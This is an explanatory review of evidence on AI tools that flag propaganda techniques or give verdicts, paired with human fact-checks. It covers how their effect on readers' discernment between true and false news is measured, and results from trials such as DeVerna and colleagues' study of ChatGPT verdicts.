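# Pairing AI Content-Analysis Tools with Fact-Checkers: The Evidence on Susceptibility to Misinformation

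## What a paired tool does and why flags are joined to fact-checks

A paired tool is software that flags a text as doubtful or manipulative and shows the reader what independent human fact-checkers found about the claim in it. A language model or a smaller text classifier does the flagging automatically. Several university teams have built browser extensions that flag text on news pages, and social media companies have paid fact-checkers to rule on posts. Designers who combine flags with fact-checks hope to improve what researchers call discernment, the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones.

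### Misinformation, propaganda and fact-checks

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is wrong. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) limits disinformation to falsehoods intended to harm. Propaganda can rest on true claims and serve harmless or even good ends. Its standard definition, from 1938, covers any expression deliberately designed to steer other people's opinions or actions towards a chosen end, which includes a health ministry leaflet that urges vaccination with accurate figures.

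A fact-check is a finding about a specific claim, published with evidence by a person or organisation independent of whoever made the claim. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages for the Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University. Most are small. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees.

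The International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism institute, also sets standards for its members. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists 31 criteria under five headings: fairness, sources, funding, method and corrections. A member must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant, set out the evidence for and against the claim, and name every funder that supplies 5% or more of its revenue. An organisation cannot join if a state, party or politician controls its editorial work. It can take state money if the state has no say over its editorial decisions, so independence here depends on who controls the findings.

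### What the software looks for

A technique flag names a persuasion technique, such as loaded language. Most current tools take their list of techniques from one line of research. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) defined eighteen techniques. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) cut these to fourteen for a public competition by merging rare ones and dropping one.

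| Technique | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional force, good or bad |
| Name calling, labelling | Gives the target a label that the audience hates, fears or admires |
| Repetition | Repeats a message until the audience accepts it |
| Exaggeration, minimisation | Makes something seem bigger or smaller than it is |
| Doubt | Questions the credibility of someone or something |
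| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Wins support by stirring anxiety about the alternative |
| Flag-waving | Plays on national or group feeling |
| Causal oversimplification | Gives one cause, or one scapegoat, where there are several |
| Slogans | Uses a brief, striking phrase |
| Appeal to authority | Treats an authority's support as sufficient proof |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presents two options as the only ones |
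| Thought-terminating cliché | Shuts down discussion with a stock phrase |
| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | Diverts attention from the actual argument |
| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum | Points to who else likes the idea: everybody, or a hated group |

To train and test the competing systems, six professional annotators marked 8,981 snippets in 536 news articles. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences with a third. Agreement between individual annotators' labels and the final ones averaged 0.6, where 1 is perfect, so even trained readers often disagree about where a technique begins or which technique it is.

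Software does the same job with varying success. *Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026) describes a two-stage tool from John Jay College in New York. A small classifier on the user's own machine gives each sentence a probability of being propaganda, and the tool colours the sentence yellow from 0.50 and red above 0.75. Only the coloured sentences, about 13 to 20% of an article, go to a large language model, which names the technique and explains it. The model's answer never changes the colour, so if it finds no technique, the sentence stays highlighted with a blank explanation. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes another tool, which looks for 23 techniques and has a slider to hide less confident flags. Its classifier scored 41.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of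 techniques found, and 23.7 when every technique counted equally.

Other software rates the source or the claim. A credibility score is an automated rating of how reliable a post, article or outlet is. The Factual, a commercial service, computes one from the site's sourcing history, the author's record and the range of sources in the article. An AI verdict is an AI system's judgement that a claim is true, false or uncertain. Some software is more for fact-checkers than for readers, and ranks sentences by whether they contain a factual claim worth checking. An origin label is a notice that someone made an image or text with AI, and doesn't indicate whether the content is true.

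### One sentence through a paired tool

Suppose a local news site wrote, "Cowardly bureaucrats have let nitrate in our tap water triple since 2020." The first steps below follow a browser extension that Hoferer, Jones and colleagues built at the University of Zurich and described in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025).

The reader selects the sentence, right-clicks and chooses propaganda detection. The extension sends the text to a server, which passes it to a language model (GPT-4o in the Zurich version) with instructions to look for the fourteen techniques. The model returns the phrases it classifies as manipulative, with a technique and an explanation for each. The extension then finds those phrases on the page again and highlights them. The reader sees "Cowardly bureaucrats" in colour, the label "name calling", and an explanation that the phrase attacks the officials'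 character without giving evidence of what they did, but the tool has not yet checked the claim about nitrate.

A paired tool also reduces the sentence to its checkable part, "nitrate in the town's tap water has tripled since 2020", and compares this with an archive of claims that fact-checkers have already examined. This comparison is called claim matching. A common method turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that differently worded versions of a claim have similar numbers, and then picks the closest match. The closest match is sometimes wrong, because a fact-check about the next town, or about river water, could score almost as high as the right one.

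Suppose the archive holds a fact-check of the article's claim, in which the fact-checkers checked the water company's laboratory records and found a rise of a fifth. The tool then shows that finding beside the article, with the fact-checking organisation's name, the date and a link to the evidence. If the archive holds no such fact-check, the tool can honestly display only that it found none, which leaves the question open.

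### Why a technique flag cannot settle whether a claim is true

Rewriting the sentence as "Nitrate in the town's tap water has tripled since 2020" removes the name calling, but the claim is still false. Changing it to "Cowardly bureaucrats have let nitrate in our tap water rise by a fifth" brings the flag back even though the claim is now true, because the flag depends on the wording and not on the actual nitrate level.

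This limit is built into the list of techniques. Da San Martino and colleagues admitted only those that an annotator can judge from the text itself, without looking anything up. They left out card stacking, the selective use of evidence, because recognising it means comparing several sources. That was sensible for a competition, since it made the labels feasible, but it removed much of what makes false claims persuasive. (Exaggeration is an awkward survivor. To know that a writer has inflated something, one has to know its real size.)

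*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 23 techniques of the later, longer list with 48 strategies found in misinformation that fact-checkers had examined. Many of the 48 have no counterpart among the techniques, and most of these concern evidence: fabrication, cherry-picking, misleading statistics and false attribution. Even a perfect technique detector would therefore miss an invented quotation in plain prose.

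Tools also flag accurate text. One published example of name calling is a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus emergency "Public Enemy Number 1", a phrase its director-general did use in February 2020. *Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) found persuasion techniques in both professional fact-checks and Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write on one another's posts. On average, the notes contained no more of them than the professional fact-checks. A tool that treats persuasion techniques as a sign of falsehood would therefore warn readers against some corrections.

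Fact-checks address the claim itself, but there are few of them. Members of the fact-checking network choose claims mainly by reach and importance, so a claim about one town's water will seldom qualify, and opinions and most predictions cannot be checked when they are made. Coverage has also narrowed. The share of surveyed organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025, and the share fell for every other topic in the survey too.

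AI tools are paired with fact-checkers because software can flag every sentence at once but cannot establish the facts, while fact-checkers can establish them only for a small number of claims. A technique flag does not show whether a claim is true, but a reader who has seen flags and fact-checks agree several times may start to treat a flag as a verdict on the many sentences that have no fact-check. A designer can avoid this by flagging only text that matches an existing fact-check, though this leaves almost all of the text unmarked.

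### Four designs

Tools that combine AI with fact-checking, or appear to, come in four designs, which differ in who examined the claim and what the reader sees.

A *linked flag* is a mark on a text or post with a link to a published fact-check. The reader has to open the link to see the evidence. Facebook's owner, Meta, popularised a version in which fact-checkers rule on posts and the company labels them. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, 56.2% of the organisations it surveyed took part in the programme in 2025, the year Meta ended it in the United States.

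An *alert to fact-checkers* sends the AI's output to professionals, who decide whether to check the item and what to conclude. The public sees only the human finding. The European Union's vera.ai project developed tools for fact-checkers. CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools* describes a verification plugin and a Database of Known Fakes, which the developers refined with continuous feedback from fact-checkers. Fact-checkers seem comfortable with this division of labour. In the network's survey, 73% of organisations expected AI to play a supporting role in their work over the next three years, and 5.8% expected it to lead.

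A *retrieved fact-check* is one that an AI system finds in an archive and shows to the reader, sometimes summarized by the system. ClaimBuster works roughly this way. *Check News in One Click* (Solopova, Herman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as searching for a fact-checked claim similar to the user's text. A person checked the original claim, but software decided that the result applies to the new text. If the match or the summary is wrong, the error appears under the fact-checker's name.

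A *context panel* appears beside a text and shows background information that an AI system has found and summarised. The Zurich extension's panel, called the "contextualizer", runs a web search, discards sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check classes as "questionable", and has a language model write a short context section with a list of sources. No fact-checker reviews the claim. Hoferer and colleagues chose to supply material and let readers judge because, where most of the information is true, an AI system that must answer true or false will call too many true things false.

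Context panels are easy to mistake for fact-checks, partly because of how their makers describe them. The project page for the Zurich work, Apollolytics' *Making the Unseen Seen with an AI-assisted Propaganda Detection and Fact-Checking*, lists fact-checking among the tool's functions. A buyer or evaluator can tell the difference by asking who examined the claim and where that person published the finding. If a language model and a search engine did the checking, the tool has a context panel and is not a paired tool as defined here, however good its summaries are. The great advantage of a context panel is coverage, since it can produce a summary for the nitrate sentence within seconds of publication.

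### Who proposes such tools

University teams have built many of these tools. Besides the teams in Zurich, Lausanne and New York, Solopova and colleagues in Berlin and Bamberg made a website that checks whether news texts in seven languages are pro-Kremlin propaganda and explains the suspicious keywords. Of the 29 users who filled in its questionnaire, 58% thought the output was accurate and 34% could not tell, which is understandable because the tool classifies the text but gives no evidence about its claims.

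*Design Sketches*, published in December 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more ambitious. Its "rhetoric highlighting" would break a text into explicit and implied claims, fetch the cited passages, run classifiers for different kinds of manipulation, and show only the problems that are serious enough. By comparing citations with the cited work, it could catch some misuse of evidence that an ordinary technique flag misses. A companion proposal, "community notes for everything", would add short AI-written notes to questionable claims across the web when classifiers predict that a broad range of readers would find them helpful. Neither plan gives independent fact-checkers a fixed role, so both are closer to the context panel than to a paired tool.

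Forethought also estimated the cost of highlighting. A person reads about 30 pages of 20 sentences in an hour. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per call, an hour of reading takes 3 million tokens, which cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds at December 2025 prices. That is mostly too expensive for one reader but trivial for an article with thousands of readers, which favours tools that analyse a text once and share the result. Forethought expects the harder problems to be social, namely whether people will adopt such tools and whether they will trust the good ones and distrust the distorted ones.

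There is little concrete evidence that media literacy programmes, detectors of synthetic content, flagging tools and other such measures make societies more resilient to AI-related harms. Hoferer and colleagues did test their extension on about 500 readers, but Kimmeth and colleagues list a user study of their newer tool as future work.

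## Choosing the outcome and reading a result

A team testing its tool on readers has to decide what to measure before recruiting anyone. Researchers have measured susceptibility, the tendency to believe or share false claims, in several ways that can give different answers about the same tool. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for the UK government, lists the lack of a standard measurement framework among the field's gaps, along with its many small studies.

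### Five possible outcomes

In the simplest studies, participants rate the accuracy of false headlines, and researchers report a success if those with the tool give lower ratings. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, object that a reader may rate false headlines low out of distrust of all news, including true reports. Rejecting a true claim can also mean believing a false one. Someone who doesn't believe accurate reports that a vaccine works may well conclude that it doesn't.

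Adding true headlines helps only if the team analyses them properly. With ten true and ten false headlines, a reader who believes everything and a reader who believes nothing both get ten right. For this reason, *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* criticises the common practice of counting correct answers. Discernment is zero for both readers and positive for someone who can tell true headlines from false ones, but it doesn't show whether a reader's mistakes come from too much trust or too little.

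Studies also ask how likely people would be to share each item. Measuring sharing also requires true items, because a very active user may share a lot of false content just by sharing a lot of everything. Ticking "likely to share" in a survey has no consequences, so the answer may not match what the person does on a real feed.

Measuring actual sharing through a platform's records or a browser extension's logs avoids that problem, but few university teams have access to such data. Explicitly false posts are also rare, and a small number of people share many of them, so the logs of a few hundred readers may contain hardly any. Logs also miss people who believe a false claim but don't share it.

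Some teams, including the one in Zurich, ask readers to rate their own critical thinking. Readers who have just watched a tool highlight manipulative phrases can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear, and people can feel more critical without judging any better.

Discernment in belief is the best main outcome for a paired tool because it is what the designers hope to improve. Sharing is a good second outcome if the team can record it. Guay and colleagues accept that some projects have other goals, such as reducing the circulation of false content regardless of the effect on true content, but ask researchers to state their goal before collecting data.

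### Measuring discernment

The usual formula subtracts one average rating from another:

discernment = mean rating of true items − mean rating of false items

If people simply accept or reject each item, this becomes H − F, where H and F are the shares of true and false items they accept.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, illustrate how the same discernment score can reflect different errors. In one imaginary study, people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news. In another, they accept 80% and 50%. Discernment, the first percentage minus the second, is 30 points in both studies, but people in the first reject half of the true news, while people in the second believe half of the false news.

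Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study memory, deals with this by splitting judgement into two parts. It assumes that each headline feels more or less true to a reader, that true headlines feel truer on average, and that the two sets overlap. The reader accepts every headline that feels truer than some threshold, called the criterion. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the published plan for a large reanalysis, applies the two standard measures to news:

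d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how much truer the average true headline seems to the reader than the average false one. The criterion, c, is positive when readers wrongly reject true items more often than they wrongly accept false ones, and negative when the reverse is true.

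If readers accept 70% of true items and 40% of false ones, z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.78 and c is −0.14. The table compares these readers with the users of two imaginary tools.

| | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True items accepted | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| False items accepted | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Gap | 30 points | 30 points | 43 points |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
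| c | −0.14 | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| Right answers per 100 items, 50 of them false | 65 | 65 | 71.5 |
| Right answers per 100 items, 5 of them false | 69.5 | 60.5 | 68.4 |

Tool A cuts belief in false items by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, as its makers could truthfully advertise. But it also cuts belief in true items by 10 points, so d′ and the gap between the two are unchanged. Only c has changed, so the tool has made readers more sceptical in general. Tool B also makes readers more sceptical, but it raises d′ from 0.78 to 1.14 because nearly all of the extra doubt falls on false items.

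The last row assumes that one in twenty of the news items people read is false. In that case, Tool A's users make nine more mistakes per hundred items than people with no tool. Even Tool B's users do slightly worse, because a loss of 2 points on each of 95 true items outweighs a gain of 15 points on each of 5 false ones. With these figures, Tool B increases the number of right answers only if more than about 12% of what people read is false. Plain discernment gives equal weight to belief in a true item and disbelief in a false one. Guay and colleagues suggest that researchers might give true items more weight because true items are so much more common, as long as they fix the weights in advance.

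The gap and d′ can give different results. If a tool cut acceptance of true claims from 70% to 40% and of false claims from 40% to 10%, the gap would stay at 30 points but d′ would rise from 0.78 to 1.03. A team that chose between the measures after seeing the data could pick whichever made its tool look better. Preregistration guards against this by having the team publish its measures and analysis plan before collecting data.

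Most studies collect ratings on a scale, often with four or seven points, rather than yes-or-no answers, and then average the ratings. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that such averages partly reflect how people use the scale. Higham had come across this as a lecturer. After moving from Canada, where the average essay mark was about 70%, to Britain, where it was nearer 62%, Higham gave lower marks without thinking any worse of the essays.

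In their model, readers' ability to tell true from false news stays fixed, and only their use of a seven-point scale changes. The gap between the average ratings of true and false news is 1.00 when readers spread their answers over the scale, 1.18 when they give high ratings less readily, and 2.18 when they mostly choose 1 or 7. A researcher who looked only at the increase from 1.00 to 2.18 would conclude that discernment had more than doubled.

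Higham and colleagues recommend AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the three versions of the model it varied by only 0.019. They also reanalysed an experiment on *Bad News*, a game meant to protect players against fake news. After playing, people gave lower ratings to both true and fake posts, with a bigger drop for the fake ones, and the original researchers had interpreted this as better discernment. But AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference that could easily be chance even with 1,216 players, and players had mainly become more inclined to call things false.

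### Do interventions breed general scepticism?

People lean towards doubt even without a tool. Pfänder and Altay combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, using ratings from people who had received no intervention. They report differences in standard deviations of the ratings, so that studies with different scales can be compared. People rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news, a large gap. Their errors were also 0.32 standard deviations larger on true news than on false news. Among participants whose individual ratings were available, 59% leaned towards scepticism.

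This lean depends on which headlines researchers pick. Most of the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites. Three American studies instead collected recent headlines automatically, and their participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. A team that tests its tool only on well-known hoaxes may therefore learn little about how it performs on new headlines.

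Pfänder and Altay also cite evidence that interventions can increase this doubt. In online experiments in autumn 2022, 2,008 Americans, 2,147 Poles and 1,972 people in Hong Kong each joined one of seven groups. Six groups saw mock Facebook posts containing one of two versions of a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and the seventh was a control group. Everyone then rated three true and two false claims on a four-point scale.

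In the United States, the two fact-check versions lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 and 0.37 points, and three of the other four versions lowered them by 0.14 to 0.27. Four of the six versions, including one fact-check, also lowered ratings of true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks improved discernment. In Poland, four versions lowered ratings of true claims, none improved discernment, and one kind of news coverage made it worse. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

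These results are mildly encouraging for paired tools, since the fact-checks did better than general advice about misinformation. But participants saw the posts before they rated the claims, whereas a paired tool shows the fact-check beside the claim. Each participant also rated only five claims.

Prebunking teaches people how manipulation works before they meet it. Technique flags teach much the same lesson, so the evidence on prebunking is relevant here. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, in which several kinds of prebunking made people stricter without making them better at telling true from false. *Helping people spot misinformation*, by Stafford, discusses a reanalysis of 33 experiments with more than 37,000 participants, whose researchers concluded that prebunking improves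 discernment and adds no bias. Both analyses used signal detection theory. As long as syntheses of this size disagree, a team that builds a technique flag can't assume that it won't reduce belief in true news, and needs to measure c among its own readers.

Tests of whether readers can spot a technique have the same weakness as tests that use only false headlines. Higham and colleagues criticise an experiment in which people watched a short video about a technique, such as the false dichotomy, and then tried to identify it in a statement. Every statement was manipulative, so a viewer who had learned to see manipulation everywhere would have done just as well. A test of a technique flag also needs non-manipulative statements. It should include true claims in loaded language and false claims in plain language, because otherwise readers can score well by treating strong wording as a sign of falsehood.

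### The experiment that would test pairing

If people with a paired tool do better than people with nothing, the fact-check alone or the flag alone might have caused the improvement. Separating the two effects requires randomly assigning participants to four groups. For the sentence about nitrate in tap water, the first group sees only the article. The second sees "Cowardly bureaucrats" highlighted as name calling, and the third sees the fact-checkers' finding that nitrate rose by a fifth, with no highlighting. The fourth sees both.

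Comparing the group that got both the flag and the fact-check with the group that got only the flag shows what the fact-check adds, and comparing it with the group that got only the fact-check shows what the flag adds. A designer should care about the second comparison at least as much as the first, because if the flag adds nothing, a simpler tool that shows only fact-checks would work as well and would mark accurate text as suspicious far less often. Comparing the flag alone with nothing tests the cheapest product, which is what many readers will get when no fact-check exists.

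A trial needs a control group that receives no intervention, even if the team also measures everyone beforehand. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial of two kinds of training with 2,666 adults in Germany. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in all groups, including the control group. If the researchers had only compared people before and after training, they might have credited the training with the whole improvement.

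In the two of the four groups that get the fact-check, it has to look the same and take the same number of clicks, or the trial will partly compare layouts. The tool should also make its usual mistakes, flagging some true items and missing some false ones, and some items should have no fact-check. The team can then report results separately for items with and without a fact-check, because a large gain on the few items that have one could hide a loss on the rest if the results were averaged.

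Guay and colleagues recommend analysing such data in two steps. The first is to estimate each tool's effect on discernment, usually with a regression that accounts for each person rating many headlines and many people rating the same headline. The second is to analyse true and false items separately to find where any change came from. Tool A would fail at the first step. Tool B would pass, and the second step would show that it slightly reduced belief in true items.

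### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the team wants to be able to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none (in a two-sided test) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

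where d is the standardised difference. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, or 1,570 for all four groups. Detecting 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group and nearly 6,300 in total, because halving the effect quadruples the sample. A trial with 100 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4.

Effects that large are unlikely. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants and reports average effects of 0.35 on how credible people find misleading content and 0.23 on their stated willingness to share it. Both figures cover only misleading content, so some of the effect could be general scepticism. A flag added to a fact-check will probably have an even smaller effect, since both groups in that comparison already have the fact-check. A team should plan for an effect of 0.2 at most, and for 0.1 if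 resources allow.

Small trials can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. With 100 people per group, the margin of error around a difference is about 0.28, so a trial could find no effect even if the tool is useful. If the true effect is 0.1, the measured difference must be nearly three times as large to be statistically significant, so published successes will be exaggerated. The 2022 experiments had about 290 people per group in the United States, enough to detect differences of roughly 0.23, so their failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The non-significant overall gain of 0.15 in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, which had about 150 people in each of five groups, is also weak evidence of no effect.

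A team can also test whether a flag and a fact-check do more together than the sum of their separate effects, by subtracting the fact-check's effect without a flag from its effect with one. This calculation uses all four groups and has twice the variance of a simple comparison, so it needs twice as many people per group, about 780 to detect a difference of 0.2 and more than 3,100 to detect 0.1. Most teams will only be able to make the two simple comparisons.

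Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few headlines. If 6,000 readers all judge the same four headlines, the team learns little about how the tool will do on others. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay combined, each participant typically rated about 18 items. Some researchers also draw each person's set at random from a larger pool, which tests more headlines without lengthening the survey.

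## Flags shown without a fact-check

Fact-checkers examine so few claims that a paired tool will often have only its flag to show. In trials, flags shown on their own have had effects ranging from clear gains to harm. The results depend partly on whether the flag is about a claim's truth, a post's credibility, the persuasion technique a writer used, or how the content was made.

### AI verdicts

The most detailed evidence on AI verdicts comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They recruited 2,159 Americans who matched the national population in gender, age, race, education and party, and showed them the same 40 political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and they were split evenly between those favouring each party. One group said whether they believed each headline and a separate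 group said whether they would share it, because thinking about accuracy can change what people share.

The researchers divided both sets of people into four groups. The control group saw only the headlines. A second group saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and a third could click a button to reveal the answer. The fourth group read a human fact-check, which began with a plain verdict, then commented on the publisher's reputation and gave brief supporting details. ChatGPT's answers came from GPT-3.5, the model behind its first public version, without web search. The researchers told it that they had seen a claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true.

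GPT-3.5 labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) as false and gave unsure answers for the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three as true and four as false and giving unsure answers for the other 13. Overall, it was right about 21 of the 40 headlines.

| Change in discernment compared with the control group | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
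| AI verdict on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human fact-check always shown | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

All four AI results could easily be due to chance, but the two human results are unlikely to be. Almost all of the gain from human fact-checks came from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true headlines, while belief in false headlines hardly changed. It may be hard for a real tool to reproduce this gain, because fact-checkers mostly publish findings on claims they have reason to doubt, so their archives can seldom be used to confirm a true story.

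DeVerna and colleagues added the human fact-checks at the request of reviewers and recruited this fourth group between March and June 2024, a year after the others. The comparison with the control group is therefore not fully randomised, and anything that changed over the year could have affected it, including how familiar the headlines were. Such changes may explain part of the 18-point gain, but probably not all of it. Participants who saw the AI verdicts knew that ChatGPT had written them, while the fourth group knew only that it would see fact-checking information, so reactions to the source may also have affected the results.

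The group that always saw AI verdicts did clearly worse on some headlines than its average shows. Belief in the four true headlines that GPT-3.5 called false was 12.8 points lower than in the control group. For the two false headlines on which the model was unsure, belief was 9.1 points higher and willingness to share was 9.8 points higher. Together, these differences in belief account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in discernment (4/20 × 12.8 + 2/20 × 9.1). The clearest benefit was an 11.1-point increase in willingness to share the three true headlines that the model confirmed.

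Participants who could choose whether to see the verdicts opened them for slightly more than half of the headlines. About half of them opened 37 of the 40 verdicts on average, and the rest opened seven or eight. People who opened a verdict that correctly labeled a headline false were 29 points *more* likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share every kind of headline.

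This doesn't mean that reading the verdicts made people gullible. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and opened the verdict to confirm their view or to see whether the AI was wrong. In the randomised comparison, offering the button had almost no effect. A team that only compared people who clicked with people who didn't, which is easy to do with a tool's usage logs, would have concluded that the verdicts did serious harm.

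The trial doesn't test pairing, because nobody saw both an AI verdict and a human fact-check.

### How accurate AI verdicts are now

GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Its main weakness in this trial was judging recent true stories, and web search can address that. The false headlines were older than the true ones, so they were more likely to be in the model's training data.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 test by the American public radio network and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The test used one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The researchers put the questions to six chatbots with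 web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

An answer counted as a success only if it opened by correcting the false narrative, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time on average. They were also less likely than an ordinary page of search results to leave a false narrative completely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked the narrative in most cases, Microsoft Bing's failed to in most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

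NewsGuard's own audits give similar figures for chatbots. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated false news claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had meanwhile made chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web, which made them more useful for some questions but also exposed them to more falsehoods. The Decoder gives August 2025 rates of 10% for Claude, about 17% for Gemini and almost 50% for Perplexity. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for 11 chatbots at just over 28% in January 2026.

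By this measure, GPT-3.5, at 90% in 2023, would outperform the 2026 chatbots, although the newer systems are far more capable. The 2026 questions were harder, since they concerned recent events and half of them assumed the falsehood was true. The bigger problem is that these audits use only false claims, so they don't measure how often a current chatbot rejects true news, which was the most damaging mistake in DeVerna and colleagues' trial. Before a team shows AI verdicts to readers, it needs to test its own model on recent true stories as well.

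Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers have also found that models may do much better on such questions once their training data includes fact-checking articles, so AI verdicts depend partly on the work of human fact-checkers. Even good answers can be poorly sourced. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

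The position of a caveat matters too. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. The answer mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph and at the end. NPR did not count this as a success, and a reader who stopped after the first few lines would have believed the story.

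### Credibility indicators

Readers on social media usually see other people's reactions along with a post, and these could weaken or strengthen the effect of a flag. *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on this, with 538 and 1,098 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged ten news stories about COVID-19, drawn from a pool of 20 true and 20 false ones. In the first experiment, participants gave an initial judgement, saw earlier participants' judgements of the same story, then gave a final judgement. They also said how likely they were to share the story.

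Some participants saw no AI prediction, some saw one before their initial judgement and some saw one afterwards. The prediction was only a label, real or fake, from a small text classifier that the researchers had tuned to classify 75% of the true stories and 75% of the false ones correctly. Participants did not learn during the experiment which predictions were wrong.

People moved towards the AI's prediction whether or not it was right. Correct predictions raised the accuracy of their final judgements by 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations, and wrong ones lowered it. Across all stories, the first experiment showed no clear effect. The second experiment added pictures to the stories and included groups who didn't see other people's judgements. It found the same pattern and measured discernment, which rose with correct predictions and fell with wrong ones. When people saw the prediction first,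 its effects were larger among those who could also see other people's opinions.

The timing of the prediction made little difference to accuracy but changed how people reached their answers. Those who saw it first were more likely to start out agreeing with it, while those who saw it later were more likely to switch to the AI's prediction when it contradicted their first judgement. Lu and colleagues suspect that the people who switched took the disagreement as a sign that the AI had information they lacked.

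Suppose a flag raises accuracy by *g* when it is right and lowers it by *l* when it is wrong, and is right for a share *a* of items. It then helps overall only if

*a* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Based on a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the loss from a wrong prediction was about twice the gain from a right one in the first experiment and about 1.25 times the gain in the second. An indicator like this would therefore need to be right about 68% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second for the gains to offset the losses. The first experiment's indicator was right 75% of the time, only a little above its threshold, which fits the lack of a clear overall effect. These thresholds assume that half of the stories are false, so they don't apply to a real feed.

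A finer scale might let readers take the AI's uncertainty into account. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple "true" or "false" with a pie chart that gave the probability of each. The 537 American participants each rated one health post from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), saw the AI's assessment with a short explanation, and rated the post again. The AI was a mock-up that always leaned toward the correct answer. It gave true posts a 60 to 95% probability of being true, and false posts 5 to 40%.

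Ratings moved in the direction of the assessment, by an average of 1.8 points when it was true or mostly true and 3.4 points when it was false or mostly false. After a favourable assessment, 13% switched from disbelief to belief, while 56% switched from belief to disbelief after an unfavourable one. Most people had found the posts believable at first, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

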